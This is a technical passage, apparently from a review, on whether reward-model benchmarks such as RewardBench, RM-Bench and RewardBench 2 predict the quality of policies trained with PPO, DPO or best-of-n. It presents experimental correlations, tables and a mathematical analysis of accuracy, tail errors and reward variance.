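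Measuring accuracy on on-policy answers, the ones the reward model will score during training, gave mixed results. The researchers compared five test sets, one with RewardBench's original answers and four with answers from a single language model each. On-policy answers gave the highest correlation of the five for PPO (0.648, against 0.610 with the original answers) and the lowest for best-of-n (0.644, against 0.753). The figures for single-model test sets typically varied by about 0.04 from one random sample of answers to the next, so the PPO improvement could be due to chance.

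The quality of the answers in the test pairs affected how well accuracy predicted policy results more than which model had written them. Wen and colleagues ranked many answers to each prompt by gold reward and built test pairs from different parts of the ranking. Accuracy predicted best-of-n results best when the preferred answers came from the middle of the ranking and the rejected ones from lower down. It predicted PPO results best when the preferred answers came from near the top and the rejected ones from the middle. PPO pushes the policy further towards high-reward answers than best-of-n does, so the reward model has to tell good answers from fairly good ones. Early RLHF teams had found that people and reward models disagreed most about such pairs.

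Adding more answers to each prompt helped a little. Five answers form ten pairs and also allow measures that need a longer ranking, such as NDCG, which comes from web search.

| Measure | Spearman correlation, best-of-n | Spearman correlation, PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, two answers per prompt | 0.635 | 0.642 |
| Accuracy, five answers | 0.656 | 0.671 |
| NDCG, five answers | 0.655 | 0.658 |
| Chatterjee's ξ, five answers | 0.677 | 0.688 |
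| Calibration error, five answers | 0.173 | 0.063 |

Accuracy on five answers per prompt was also steadier. Its correlation with best-of-n results varied by 0.015 between samples, compared with 0.039 for two answers. Part of the benefit came from having more data, but five answers per prompt still did better than two with the total number of answers held constant. This advantage shrank as the test set grew. The researchers also simulated noisy labellers and held the number of comparisons constant, since developers pay for comparisons. Extra answers per prompt then helped with best-of-n, up to a point, but made no significant difference for PPO.

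Chatterjee's ξ, a recent measure of how closely one ranking depends on another, did slightly better. To calculate it, one lists the answers in gold order and adds up the jumps in the proxy's ranks from each answer to the next. A perfectly reversed ranking has the same small jumps as a perfect one and gets the same score, so ξ would be risky to use alone.

Bai and colleagues had used calibration to check whether score gaps matched how often people preferred the higher-scored answer, but here it was a very poor predictor of policy performance. A reward model that gives every answer the same score predicts a 50% chance for each pair. Guessing is right 50% of the time, so the model is perfectly calibrated, but it cannot improve a policy.

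Finally, the researchers repeated the PPO experiment with different KL penalties.

| KL penalty | Spearman correlation | Mean reciprocal rank of the most accurate proxy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| 0.01 | 0.501 | 0.495 |
| 0.05 | 0.669 | 0.396 |
| 0.10 | 0.627 | 0.375 |

With a moderate penalty, accuracy predicted the overall order better but the single best choice less well. Wen and colleagues think the penalty makes PPO more stable but limits how much the best reward model can outperform the others. The first row uses the same reward models and penalty as the main experiment, where the correlation was 0.610, so the correlation may vary by more than 0.1 between sets of PPO runs.

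### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

Wen and colleagues had no human judges in their main experiment. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had members of the public judge their trained policies through Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one.

Frick and colleagues first built a two-part benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). One part contains 16,038 pairs of answers from 20 chatbots, labeled with users' votes. The other contains 2,555 prompts with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics and coding problems, and 32 attempts at each. They calculated 12 metrics from this data.

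Seven use the human votes:

- Accuracy is the share of single votes that the reward model predicts, leaving out ties.
- Spearman and Kendall correlations compare the reward model's ranking of the 20 chatbots with the users' ranking.
- Row-wise Pearson correlation compares the chatbots' win rates against one another.
- Separability, confidence agreement and the Brier score measure how confidently the reward model tells chatbots apart and whether that confidence is justified.

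Five use the checkable answers:

- Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model prefers the correct answer to an incorrect one.
- The area under the ROC curve measures how well the scores separate correct answers from incorrect ones.
- Three metrics come from best-of-k selection with k from 1 to 32. They are the highest success rate, the success rate at 32, and the average squared shortfall from perfect selection.

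To find out which metrics predicted the results of training, the researchers chose nine popular reward models that did well on RewardBench. They generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta. For each prompt, they paired each reward model's highest-scoring answer, as the preferred one, with a random lower-ranked answer, as the rejected one. They then used DPO to train nine copies of the language model, one on each reward model's pairs.

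Over six days in September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes on the nine policies and three untrained models. The researchers converted the votes into Arena scores with the Bradley-Terry model.

| Reward model | Accuracy on human votes | Spearman correlation for 20 chatbots | Arena score of trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1209 |
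| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1189 |
| None (original model) | – | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 |

Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the original model. Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so these four are effectively tied with the original and with one another. The best policy leads the worst by only 44 points, which means it should win about 56% of votes between them.

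Accuracy on human votes was the best predictor of a policy's Arena score. Row-wise Pearson correlation, separability and confidence agreement had some predictive value, and the Spearman and Kendall correlations had almost none. On the checkable answers, accuracy and the area under the ROC curve predicted the score better than the three best-of-k metrics, but less well than accuracy on human votes.

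Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model ranked the 20 chatbots almost exactly as users did, with the highest Spearman correlation of the nine models, but had the lowest accuracy on individual votes. Errors on single pairs can cancel out over thousands of comparisons between chatbots, but they don't cancel in the same way when a policy learns from one pair per prompt. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, the team's own summary, suggests using accuracy to choose a reward model for training and Spearman correlation to choose a judge for ranking chatbots.

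Even accuracy on human votes left much unexplained. A baseline that almost always prefers the longer answer scored 59.8%, beating three of the nine reward models. One of those three, OffsetBias, was used to train the fourth-best policy. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the Arena scores for length and formatting, correlations with the human-vote metrics fell slightly, while correlations with the correctness metrics stayed the same.

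The researchers also found that a reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted the outcome better than its average accuracy. They compared accuracy on several kinds of prompts, such as coding, mathematics and easy questions, and the correlation with the outcome peaked at 0.80 when they gave the most weight to the lowest results. They suggest that a policy can exploit any area where its reward model is weak.

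The experiment's design suited accuracy. DPO used each reward model only to choose the preferred and rejected answers, so only the order of the scores mattered, not the size of the gaps between them. The policy also never generated new answers for the reward model to score, which left less room for overoptimization. Frick and colleagues accept that PPO may require different qualities in a reward model, and that their results apply to one starting model and one training method.

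### How weak is a "weak" correlation?

Wen and colleagues call the relationship a "weak positive correlation", although many researchers would call 0.61 moderate and 0.75 strong. Their description of accuracy in their conference slides, "useful but limited", is more helpful. In their main experiment with PPO, the more accurate of two reward models produced the better policy roughly three times out of four. Accuracy is therefore useful for discarding poor candidates, but a developer who used it to make the final choice would often be wrong.

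These figures also come from favourable conditions. The labels came from a gold model, so there was no human disagreement, the test prompts matched the policy's prompts, and the reward models differed mainly in how many wrong labels they had learned from. When Wen and colleagues trained reward models on different amounts of data, the correlation was significantly lower than for reward models of different sizes trained on the same data. They suggest this was because the models trained on different amounts of data were too similar in accuracy. In a more realistic check, they used publicly available reward models to choose the best of 32 answers and had GPT-4o grade the chosen answers. RewardBench accuracy was positively correlated with the grades, but reward models with similar accuracy gave noticeably different results.

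A correlation is usually lower when the candidates are close together, as leading reward models often are. Across the nine reward models in the table above, accuracy on human votes has a correlation of 0.71 with Arena scores. The correlation falls to 0.28 without the two Athene models, which had the highest values on both measures. But a wide spread does not guarantee a high correlation. The four reward models that Ivison and colleagues tested differed by 19 points on RewardBench, yet their order there did not match the order of the policies trained with them using PPO.

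The studies tested too few reward models to settle the matter. With nine reward models, an observed correlation of 0.71 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9, by the standard formula. Frick and colleagues also compared dozens of combinations of metrics and prompt categories against the same nine outcomes, so the highest correlations are probably partly due to luck. Wen and colleagues' 90 combinations likewise come from only ten reward models, and their PPO results from ten trained policies, so their experiment provides much less information than 90 separate experiments would.

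Razin and colleagues later cited evidence of this kind when they argued that accuracy alone may not show how well a reward model will train a policy. But the results also depend heavily on whose labels and which pairs are used to measure accuracy. Frick and colleagues found that RewardBench scores were negatively correlated with the Arena scores of their nine policies. The policy trained with Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model, which led RewardBench that October, was no better than the model it started from. For the same nine policies, accuracy on votes from Chatbot Arena was the best predictor the researchers found.

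## 2024 to 2026: benchmarks redesigned to predict training results

RewardBench's scores often failed to predict the results of training, possibly in part because of its test pairs. The right and wrong answers in a pair usually came from different writers, so a reward model could pick the right one by its style. In late 2024, researchers began to build benchmarks without such clues, and most also checked whether the new scores predicted the results of using the reward models.

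### Content against style

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which one reward model scored explanations of Schrödinger's cat. A correct explanation, which said that the cat illustrates superposition, scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the explanation wrong but only lowered the score to 4.47. A longer explanation with the same mistake scored 4.66.

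RM-Bench contains 1,327 prompts about general knowledge, safety, math and code. For most of them, GPT-4o wrote both the right answer and the wrong one, so recognising which model wrote an answer doesn't help. Each answer comes in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings. Pairing each version of the right answer with each version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. *AdaJudge* (2026), which still uses the benchmark, classes three as easy because the right answer has the more elaborate style, three as normal because the styles match, and three as hard because the wrong answer is more elaborate.

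The leading model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, was right in 89.0% of easy comparisons, 74.7% of normal ones and 46.6% of hard ones, where guessing would get 50%. Thirteen of the top 20 models scored below 50% on the hard comparisons. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct had the best hard score of the 20 (69.4%) but the worst easy score (57.5%). This suggests a bias towards plain answers, so a high hard score doesn't prove that a model ignores style.

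Liu and colleagues also compared four reward models' benchmark scores with the results of policies trained on them with PPO. The correlation was 0.55 for RM-Bench and 0.21 for RewardBench. In their summary, they call the RM-Bench correlation strong, but it is not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.07). That p-value is consistent with 12 data points from four reward models on three kinds of task, which is much weaker evidence than 12 separate reward models would provide.

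### One right answer among many

*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) supplemented ordinary pairs with lists of answers to imitate best-of-n sampling, in which a reward model must find the best of many answers. Each list has one winner and at least two losers, and a reward model passes only if it scores the winner above every loser. The benchmark uses about 3,200 prompts from real users, covering 49 kinds of situation, and answers from 14 language models. GPT-4 graded the answers, and its preferences matched those of human annotators on 75% to 78% of a sample.

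The 19 reward models and AI judges scored an average of 17.5 points lower on the lists than on the pairs. Some decline is inevitable, because a model that picks the better answer in each comparison 80% of the time, independently of the others, would pick it over two worse answers only 64% of the time. The lists are more useful for separating models that score the same on pairs. InternLM2-20B-Reward and Gemini 1.5 Pro both chose the more helpful answer in 76.3% of pairs, but InternLM2 passed 58.5% of the helpfulness lists and Gemini passed 53.6%.

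Zhou and colleagues then used reward models to pick the best of five answers. RMB's rankings predicted the quality of the chosen answers better than RewardBench's did, and RMB's lists generally predicted it better than its pairs. The researchers did not try reinforcement learning, which they considered too slow and unstable for this purpose.

RewardMATH tests whether a reward model ranks one correct solution to a math problem above nine wrong ones. *AceMath* (2024), a project that trained its own math reward model, reports that accuracy on RewardBench's version of the same problems exceeds 95%, while most reward models score about 30% or lower on RewardMATH. Guessing would score 10%. The extra wrong answers explain only part of the drop, because a model with a 95% chance of winning each comparison, independent of the others, would beat all nine wrong answers 63% of the time.

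People wrote the correct solutions in RewardBench, which are short and skip steps. For RewardMATH, GPT-4 also rewrote these solutions to make them look more like the wrong ones. According to the project's own page, *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, RewardMATH scores correlate strongly with the results of optimized policies, while RewardBench scores correlate only weakly.

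### Verdicts that change with the wording

RewardBench's developers had warned that the format of its math pairs might reveal the label. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) showed that it did. Every correct solution puts the final answer in a box, and every incorrect one puts it under a heading. Swapping the two formats lowered accuracy from over 95% to as low as 73%.

This was one of 28 changes they made to RewardBench's pairs. Others added typos, put spaces around punctuation or paraphrased the text. None of the 28 should affect which answer is better, although an automatic paraphrase may occasionally alter the meaning. Of seven ordinary reward models, the one that was most accurate on the original pairs lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes.

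Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase. For each answer, they minimised

loss = (score − human rating)² + 10 × (score − score of the paraphrase)².

| RewardBench section | Standard model, original pairs | Standard model, changed pairs | Paraphrase-trained model, original pairs | Paraphrase-trained model, changed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
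| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The paraphrase-trained model was less accurate on every section of the original benchmark. But when the researchers used each model to select the best of 64 answers and to choose answers for training a policy, an AI judge consistently favoured the results from the paraphrase-trained model, which won up to 59% of the comparisons. The judge was the same language model that had written the paraphrases, so it may have shared some of the preferences that the reward model learned from them.

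*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether a reward model prefers a different answer when the prompt calls for one. Each of its 1,097 items has four answers in different styles and four prompts, and a different answer is best for each prompt. For example, a short, formal answer is best for a user who wants a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and a long, casual one for a user who has to explain it to teenagers. Each prompt also has two paraphrases, which should not change the ranking.

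The best of 24 reward models chose the right answer in 70.0% of pairs, but ranked it first among all four answers only 49.3% of the time. Guessing would give 50% and 25%. If the model's errors had been independent, it would have ranked the right answer first about 34% of the time, so its errors were concentrated on certain prompts.

### Sixteen ways to build a test

Most of these benchmarks changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell which ones helped. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (2025), Kim, Kang and colleagues separated these changes by building 16 tests from the same math problems. They chose math because a solution's correctness can serve as the gold reward, with no disagreement among labellers.

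They first measured how badly each of 14 reward models led to overoptimization. A policy wrote 1,024 solutions to each of 500 problems, and each reward model picked its favourite from samples of increasing size. This produced two curves, one for the reward model's score and one for the gold reward. The researchers fitted both with the best-of-n formula from OpenAI's work on overoptimization and calculated

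γ = (area between the two curves) / (area under the gold curve).

If γ is 0, the two curves coincide, so a rise in the reward model's score reflects an equal rise in quality. If the area between the curves is 40% of the area under the gold curve, γ is 0.4.

Reward models with a lower γ also produced better policies with PPO, with an r² above 0.7. (r², the square of the correlation, ranges from 0 for no linear relationship to 1 for a perfect one.) But measuring γ takes more than 500,000 scores per reward model, so Kim and colleagues looked for a test that would predict γ with less computation.

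The table shows eight of the 16 designs. "Pairs" is the share of pairs the reward model orders correctly, and "all" is the share of problems on which it scores every right answer above every wrong one.

| Right answers | Wrong answers | Measure | r² with γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One by a person | One by GPT-4 before RLHF | Pairs | 0.03 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | One by GPT-4 before RLHF | Pairs | 0.18 |
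| One rewritten by GPT-4o | One by a randomly chosen model | Pairs | 0.82 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | One GPT-4o answer in three styles | All | 0.21 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine by randomly chosen models | All | 0.94 |
| One GPT-4o answer in three styles | One GPT-4o answer in three styles | Pairs | 0.41 |
| Three by randomly chosen models | Three by randomly chosen models | Pairs | 0.89 |
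| Three by randomly chosen models | Three by randomly chosen models | All | 0.94 |

The first row is RewardBench's design for math, the fifth is close to RewardMATH's, and the sixth is close to RM-Bench's. The third row uses pairwise accuracy with one pair per problem, as RewardBench does, but r² rises from 0.03 to 0.82. Better test answers therefore improved the prediction far more than stricter scoring did.

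Kim and colleagues advise benchmark designers to make right and wrong answers as similar as possible apart from correctness. The solutions written by people averaged 219 tokens, compared with 407 for GPT-4o's rewritten versions, so a reward model's preference for shorter or longer answers could decide many comparisons. Kim and colleagues also recommend several right and wrong answers per problem, from many language models. Rewriting one answer in three styles adds little variety, and in practice reward models have to score answers from many sources.

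They warn against choosing a design just because it predicts γ well. One design had an r² close to 0.9 for γ but only 0.74 for PPO results, while another reached 0.83 for PPO results. They compare this to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. With at most 14 reward models, though, chance could easily explain this gap.

The researchers also ran a test with three right and three wrong answers per prompt on code and safety, using nine reward models and best-of-16 sampling. On code, this test predicted results better than RewardBench and RM-Bench did. On safety, its ranking of the reward models matched the results fairly well, with a Spearman correlation above 0.6, but r² was not significant. RM-Bench's safety scores had a strong negative correlation with the results.

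The advice is harder to apply to open-ended questions. A benchmark designer can make two solutions to an equation differ only in correctness, but clarity, length and tone are part of what makes a letter or an explanation good.

### RewardBench 2

The second version of RewardBench, released in 2025, follows similar principles. Malik and colleagues collected 1,865 prompts in six sections.

| Section | Prompts | Right answer | Wrong answers |
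|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Accurate | Contain factual errors, often subtle ones |
| Precise Instruction Following | 160 | Obeys a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | Break the rule |
| Math | 183 | Correct | Incorrect |
| Safety | 450 | Refuses or helps, as the guidelines require | Do the opposite |
| Focus | 495 | Responds to the question | Respond to a slightly different question |
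| Ties | 102 | Any of several valid answers | Invalid |

About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users. Many earlier benchmarks reused prompts from language model tests, so a reward model's score could predict results on those tests partly because the questions were the same. Malik and colleagues made sure their prompts did not overlap with those in 20 such tests.

The answers come from 20 language models and some human writers. The researchers found that reward models give slightly higher scores to the writing of the language model they started from, so a wide mixture makes the comparison fairer. In Precise Instruction Following, however, all four answers to a prompt come from the same model, because otherwise a well-written answer that broke the rule might deserve a higher score than a poor one that obeyed it.

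Outside the Ties section, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones, and the reward model has to score the right one highest. Random guessing would therefore score 25%. The final score is the average of the six section scores, so one prompt in Ties counts almost five times as much as one in Focus.

Models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first RewardBench, partly because they had to score the correct answer above three wrong ones instead of one. The score of Skywork's retrained 27-billion-parameter model fell from 94.3 to 75.3. The highest score was 84.1, from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which got 98.4 on Focus but 66.3 on Precise Instruction Following.

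### Scoring ties

The prompt "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven right answers, and a reward model should not strongly prefer any one of them. The Ties score therefore combines two tests. The first checks whether the model scores every right answer above every wrong one. The second checks whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring right answers.

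Suppose a reward model gives 9 to red, 4 to green and 3 to brown, which is not in the rainbow. It ranks both correct colors above brown but fails the second test. A policy trained on these scores would gain 5 points by switching from green to red, but only 1 by correcting brown to green. If green scored 8.5 instead, the reward model would pass both tests.

The Ties section takes into account the size of score gaps, while the rest of the benchmark depends only on the order of the scores. But it compares the gaps only with one another, so, like the EPIC distance, it can't detect when all the scores are too close together to train a policy effectively.

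### Best-of-16 results for 113 reward models

Malik and colleagues tested the benchmark's predictions on a much larger scale than earlier researchers had. They had Tulu 3 8B SFT, an Ai2 language model trained by imitation, write 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests of math, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. They then used each of 113 reward models to select the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. The reward models' RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with the average quality of the selected answers. The Factuality section was the best single predictor of that quality.

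The experiment's design favoured a high correlation. The reward models ranged from very good to deliberately bad, including some trained on reversed labels. The researchers also chose a fairly weak policy because stronger ones got too many of their 16 answers right, leaving few wrong answers for the reward models to distinguish from right ones.

### Seventeen PPO runs

The researchers also trained the same policy with PPO, using 17 of the reward models in separate runs, and measured its average score on nine tests. The policy averaged 54.1 before this training. In the table, a reward model is matched if it started from the policy or another model in the Tulu 3 series and its training data included the collection that supplied the PPO prompts.

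| Type of reward model | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 average | PPO average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched, strong | 68.5 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Matched, strong | 68.0 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Matched, strong | 64.9 | 51.7 | 59.9 |
| Matched, strong | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Matched, strong | 60.0 | 52.2 | 60.1 |
| Matched, strong | 59.9 | 51.2 | 59.6 |
| Matched, strong | 58.9 | 53.0 | 60.3 |
| Matched, strong | 55.5 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
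| Matched, strong | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Matched, weak | 41.4 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Matched, weak | 22.1 | 39.7 | 54.2 |
| Matched, weak | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Different starting model | 72.6 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Different starting model | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.8 |
| Different starting model | 69.5 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Different training prompts | 67.1 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Different training prompts | 65.8 | 49.2 | 58.5 |

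(The best-of-16 and PPO averages come from different sets of tests and are not comparable with each other.)

Policies trained with the nine strong, matched reward models all scored about 60, although the reward models' benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. The best policy, at 60.7, came from the reward model with the second-lowest benchmark score, 55.5. Across the nine reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.71 with best-of-16 results and at −0.26 with PPO results.

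The nine policies are effectively tied. Their scores span only 1.2 points, and two of them differed by 0.8 points even though their reward models had the same starting model, training data and settings. The negative correlation therefore does not mean that worse reward models train better policies.

Something other than the reward models may have limited these policies, since training the same starting policy with DPO gave a similar result, 60.3. Malik and colleagues also tried various settings and reported the best version saved during training. This hides any later decline from overoptimization and may have made the reward models look more alike than they would in ordinary use.

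The benchmark identified the bad reward models. One scored 22.1, close to guessing, and training with it barely changed the policy's performance. The other scored 6.1 because it usually preferred wrong answers, and the policy's score fell to 38.0. The correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is 0.72 across all 17 runs, but only 0.21 without the worst reward model.

### The cost of a mismatch

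The three reward models with the highest benchmark scores were among the worst for PPO. They started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's chatbot. Ai2 built the policy from the same base model as that chatbot, but with different later training. The highest-scoring reward model was also the best of the 17 at best-of-16, yet PPO with it raised the policy's score only from 54.1 to 54.5.

Two other reward models started from the policy model but were trained only on Skywork's preference data, whereas the PPO prompts came from Ai2's preference data. The policies trained with them scored 57.0 and 58.5, better but still below all nine in the matched group.

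The first RewardBench would not have revealed the problem either, because all five mismatched reward models scored higher on it than every matched one. Weakening the KL penalty for the reward models with a different starting model did not close the gap.

The experiment does not show why the mismatch is harmful. In the best-of-16 test, which used the same policy, the reward models based on Llama Instruct outperformed all the others. They could evidently judge the policy's original answers, so the harm seems to arise during training, when the policy's answers change and the size of the scores matters. Malik and colleagues also mention that reward variance influences training and that accuracy does not measure it.

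### Copying the recipe

Malik and colleagues conclude that good benchmark accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for successful RLHF. In their matched runs, every reward model that scored at least 49.8 trained a policy that scored close to 60, and none that scored 41.4 or less did. Above that level, the benchmark did not predict which reward model would train the best policy, and a high score did not protect against a mismatch. The exact threshold probably depends on the policy and training method, and these runs used only one of each.

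They therefore advise developers against using the checkpoint (the finished model file) at the top of the leaderboard for PPO. They suggest using its training data and settings to train a new reward model that suits the developer's own policy and prompts. For best-of-n sampling, they consider the benchmark a reasonable guide to choosing a finished model.

Two of the 17 runs provide a small test of this advice. Their reward models had the same training data, learning rate and number of passes through the data, but one started from Llama Instruct and the other from the policy itself. Starting from the policy lowered the benchmark score from 72.6 to 68.0 but raised the PPO result from 54.5 to 60.4.

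## Why accuracy can fail to predict policy quality

In one idealised case, a reward model's accuracy determines exactly how well it will improve a policy. Here, each score is the gold reward plus independent random noise, and the gold reward and the noise are both normally distributed. Wen and colleagues solved this case numerically. The exact solution below uses their assumptions but is not in their paper.

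### When accuracy is enough

Let ρ be the correlation between the reward model's scores and the gold rewards, measured on the policy's own answers. For two such answers, the gap in score and the gap in gold reward are also normally distributed, with the same correlation ρ. The reward model orders the pair correctly when both gaps have the same sign. A standard result for correlated normal variables gives the chance of this, which is the accuracy a:

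a = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, or equivalently ρ = sin(π(a − 1/2)).

If a developer could run best-of-n with the gold reward itself, the selected answer would on average be m standard deviations better than the average answer, where m depends only on n and is about 1.77 for n = 16. Selecting by the reward model's score also yields an answer m standard deviations above average, but in that score rather than in gold reward. Noise makes the score's standard deviation 1/ρ times that of the gold reward, and on average only a fraction ρ² of a score's excess over the average is real quality. The gain in gold reward is therefore ρ² × 1/ρ = ρ times the achievable gain, whatever the value of n.

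| Accuracy | 55% | 65% | 75% | 85% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the achievable gain | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.99 |

The same shares apply to training with a KL penalty if it reaches the exact optimum and both policies end up equally far from the starting policy. Each extra point of accuracy adds less to the share than the last. Raising accuracy from 65% to 75% adds 0.25, while raising it from 85% to 95% adds only 0.10.

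If reward models' errors behave like independent normal noise, the more accurate of two models always produces the better policy. So when accuracy predicts policy quality poorly, either the errors don't behave this way or the measurements are noisy.

The conditions fail, for example, when a reward model is much more accurate on some prompts than on others. A reward model with 75% accuracy on every prompt captures 0.71 of the gain. If accuracy is 90% on half the prompts and 60% on the other half, the average is still 75%, but the share falls to 0.63. With accuracies of 100% and 50%, the share is 0.50. This may help explain why Frick and colleagues found that accuracy in a reward model's weakest categories predicted results better than its average accuracy.

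### Mistakes among the best answers

Optimization favours answers with high scores, so mistakes near the top of the ranking do more damage than mistakes near the bottom, as the earlier example with four answers showed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, turned this into a formula. They place each answer on a scale from 0 to 1 by its true rank among the starting policy's answers. The reward model uses the same scale but may put answers in the wrong places. Let q(u) be the true rank of the answer that it places at u. After KL-penalised training reaches its optimum, the policy's win rate against the starting policy is

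win rate = ∫ q(u) e^(u/β) du / ∫ e^(u/β) du, with both integrals running from 0 to 1.

Training weights each answer by e^(u/β). With β = 0.1, the reward model's highest-ranked answer gets about 22,000 times the weight of its lowest-ranked one. The KL divergence from the starting policy depends only on β, not on which answers the reward model misplaces, so reward models compared at the same β produce policies equally far from the starting one.

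Suppose one reward model reverses the order of the better half of the answers and ranks everything else correctly, while another reverses only the worse half. Each model gets a pair wrong only when both answers are in the reversed half. That is a quarter of all pairs, so both models have an accuracy of 75%, but the formula gives them very different win rates.

| Reward model | Accuracy | β = 0.5 (KL 0.15) | β = 0.25 (KL 0.48) | β = 0.1 (KL 1.30) | β = 0.02 (KL 2.91) |
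|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 100% | 65.7% | 76.9% | 90.0% | 98.0% |
| Worse half reversed | 75% | 63.4% | 75.0% | 89.8% | 98.0% |
| Better half reversed | 75% | 59.7% | 63.1% | 59.5% | 52.0% |

A policy trained with the reward model that confuses the worse half of answers soon performs almost as well as one trained with a perfect reward model, but with the model that confuses the better half, the policy peaks early and further training undoes nearly all the improvement. Zhang and colleagues drew similar curves for other patterns of error. When the reward model correctly ranked just the top 10% of answers and misjudged all the rest, the policy still approached the best possible win rate at moderate KL divergence.

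They also tried to make reward models better at scoring the best answers, using rubrics as the reward models. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria that a language model checks an answer against. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each prompt, then refined it by comparing two good answers. On medical prompts, policies trained with rubrics refined on a pair of answers from a weaker model beat a reference chatbot 22.4% of the time. Using a pair from a stronger model raised this to 26.5%, and four varied pairs from strong models raised it to 34.4%. GPT-4.1 also judged the results, so the experiment shows how well the rubrics captured GPT-4.1's preferences rather than people's.

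The formula assumes that an answer's true quality fully determines its score, but real reward models give different scores to equally good answers. Still, the formula agrees with Wen and colleagues' finding that accuracy predicted PPO results best when the preferred answers in the test pairs were near the top of the gold ranking.

### Answers that training makes common

A reward model can also go wrong on answers that rarely appear in a test set. Suppose the starting policy gives a certain bad answer once in 10,000 attempts, and the reward model scores it 1 point above all other answers, which score about the same as each other. If the test pairs come from the starting policy, only about one pair in 5,000 contains the bad answer, so the mistake lowers accuracy by at most 0.02 percentage points. Best-of-16 would select the bad answer in about 0.16% of cases. But KL-penalised training with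 β = 0.1 multiplies its odds by e^10, or about 22,000, so the trained policy gives it 69% of the time.

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024), Fluri, Lang and colleagues proved that a small enough error in a learned reward guarantees low regret if the data cover every possible action in every situation. They measure error as the learned reward's average distance from the true reward over the data, relative to the range of true rewards. How small the error must be depends on how rare the rarest actions are.

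However, the guarantee can fail for any fixed level of error. If a bad policy's behaviour makes up less than a share ε of the data, some learned reward has an average error of at most ε and still makes that policy optimal. This reward can match the true reward everywhere except on the bad policy's behaviour, which is too rare in the data to push the average error above ε. Fluri and colleagues show that similar failures can also occur when a penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point, as in RLHF.

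This worst-case theorem proves that such a reward exists, not that ordinary training is likely to produce it. It concerns errors in the size of rewards, but the example above shows that pairwise accuracy has the same weakness. The condition is easy to meet for language models because any test set contains only a tiny fraction of the possible answers.

### Reward variance

So far, every failure has come from a mistake in the ranking. Razin and colleagues showed that a reward model can fail without making any, if it gives nearly equal scores to all the answers the policy is likely to write. They measure this with reward variance. For a prompt x,

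reward variance = average of (r(x, y) − average score)²,

where both averages are over answers y drawn from the policy. This equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two such answers. Accuracy uses only the sign of each gap, while reward variance uses only its size.

The simplest kind of policy shows why small gaps slow training down. Give each answer its own adjustable number, and let a higher number mean a higher probability. Without a KL penalty, training changes the number for answer y at the rate

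probability of y × (score of y − average score).

If all the likely answers have almost the same score, each one scores close to the average, so training hardly changes their probabilities. A rare answer may score far above average, but training hardly changes its probability either, because that probability is close to zero. With two equally likely answers, shrinking the gap between their scores from 1 to 0.001 makes any given improvement take 1,000 times as long.

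Razin and colleagues proved a version of this for language models in general. The time it takes for the average reward to rise by a fixed amount is at least

constant × (reward variance)^(−1/3),

where the variance is an average over the training prompts for the starting policy. The bound applies to the gold reward as well as to the reward model's own scores, and it holds with or without a KL penalty. If reward variance is 1,000 times lower, the minimum training time is 10 times longer.

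Earlier work had shown that the gradient, which determines how each training step changes the policy, shrinks when reward variance is low. But training could still be fast if the gradient grew quickly after a few steps. The new proof shows that the higher derivatives shrink too, so the gradient stays small and the policy takes a long time to improve.

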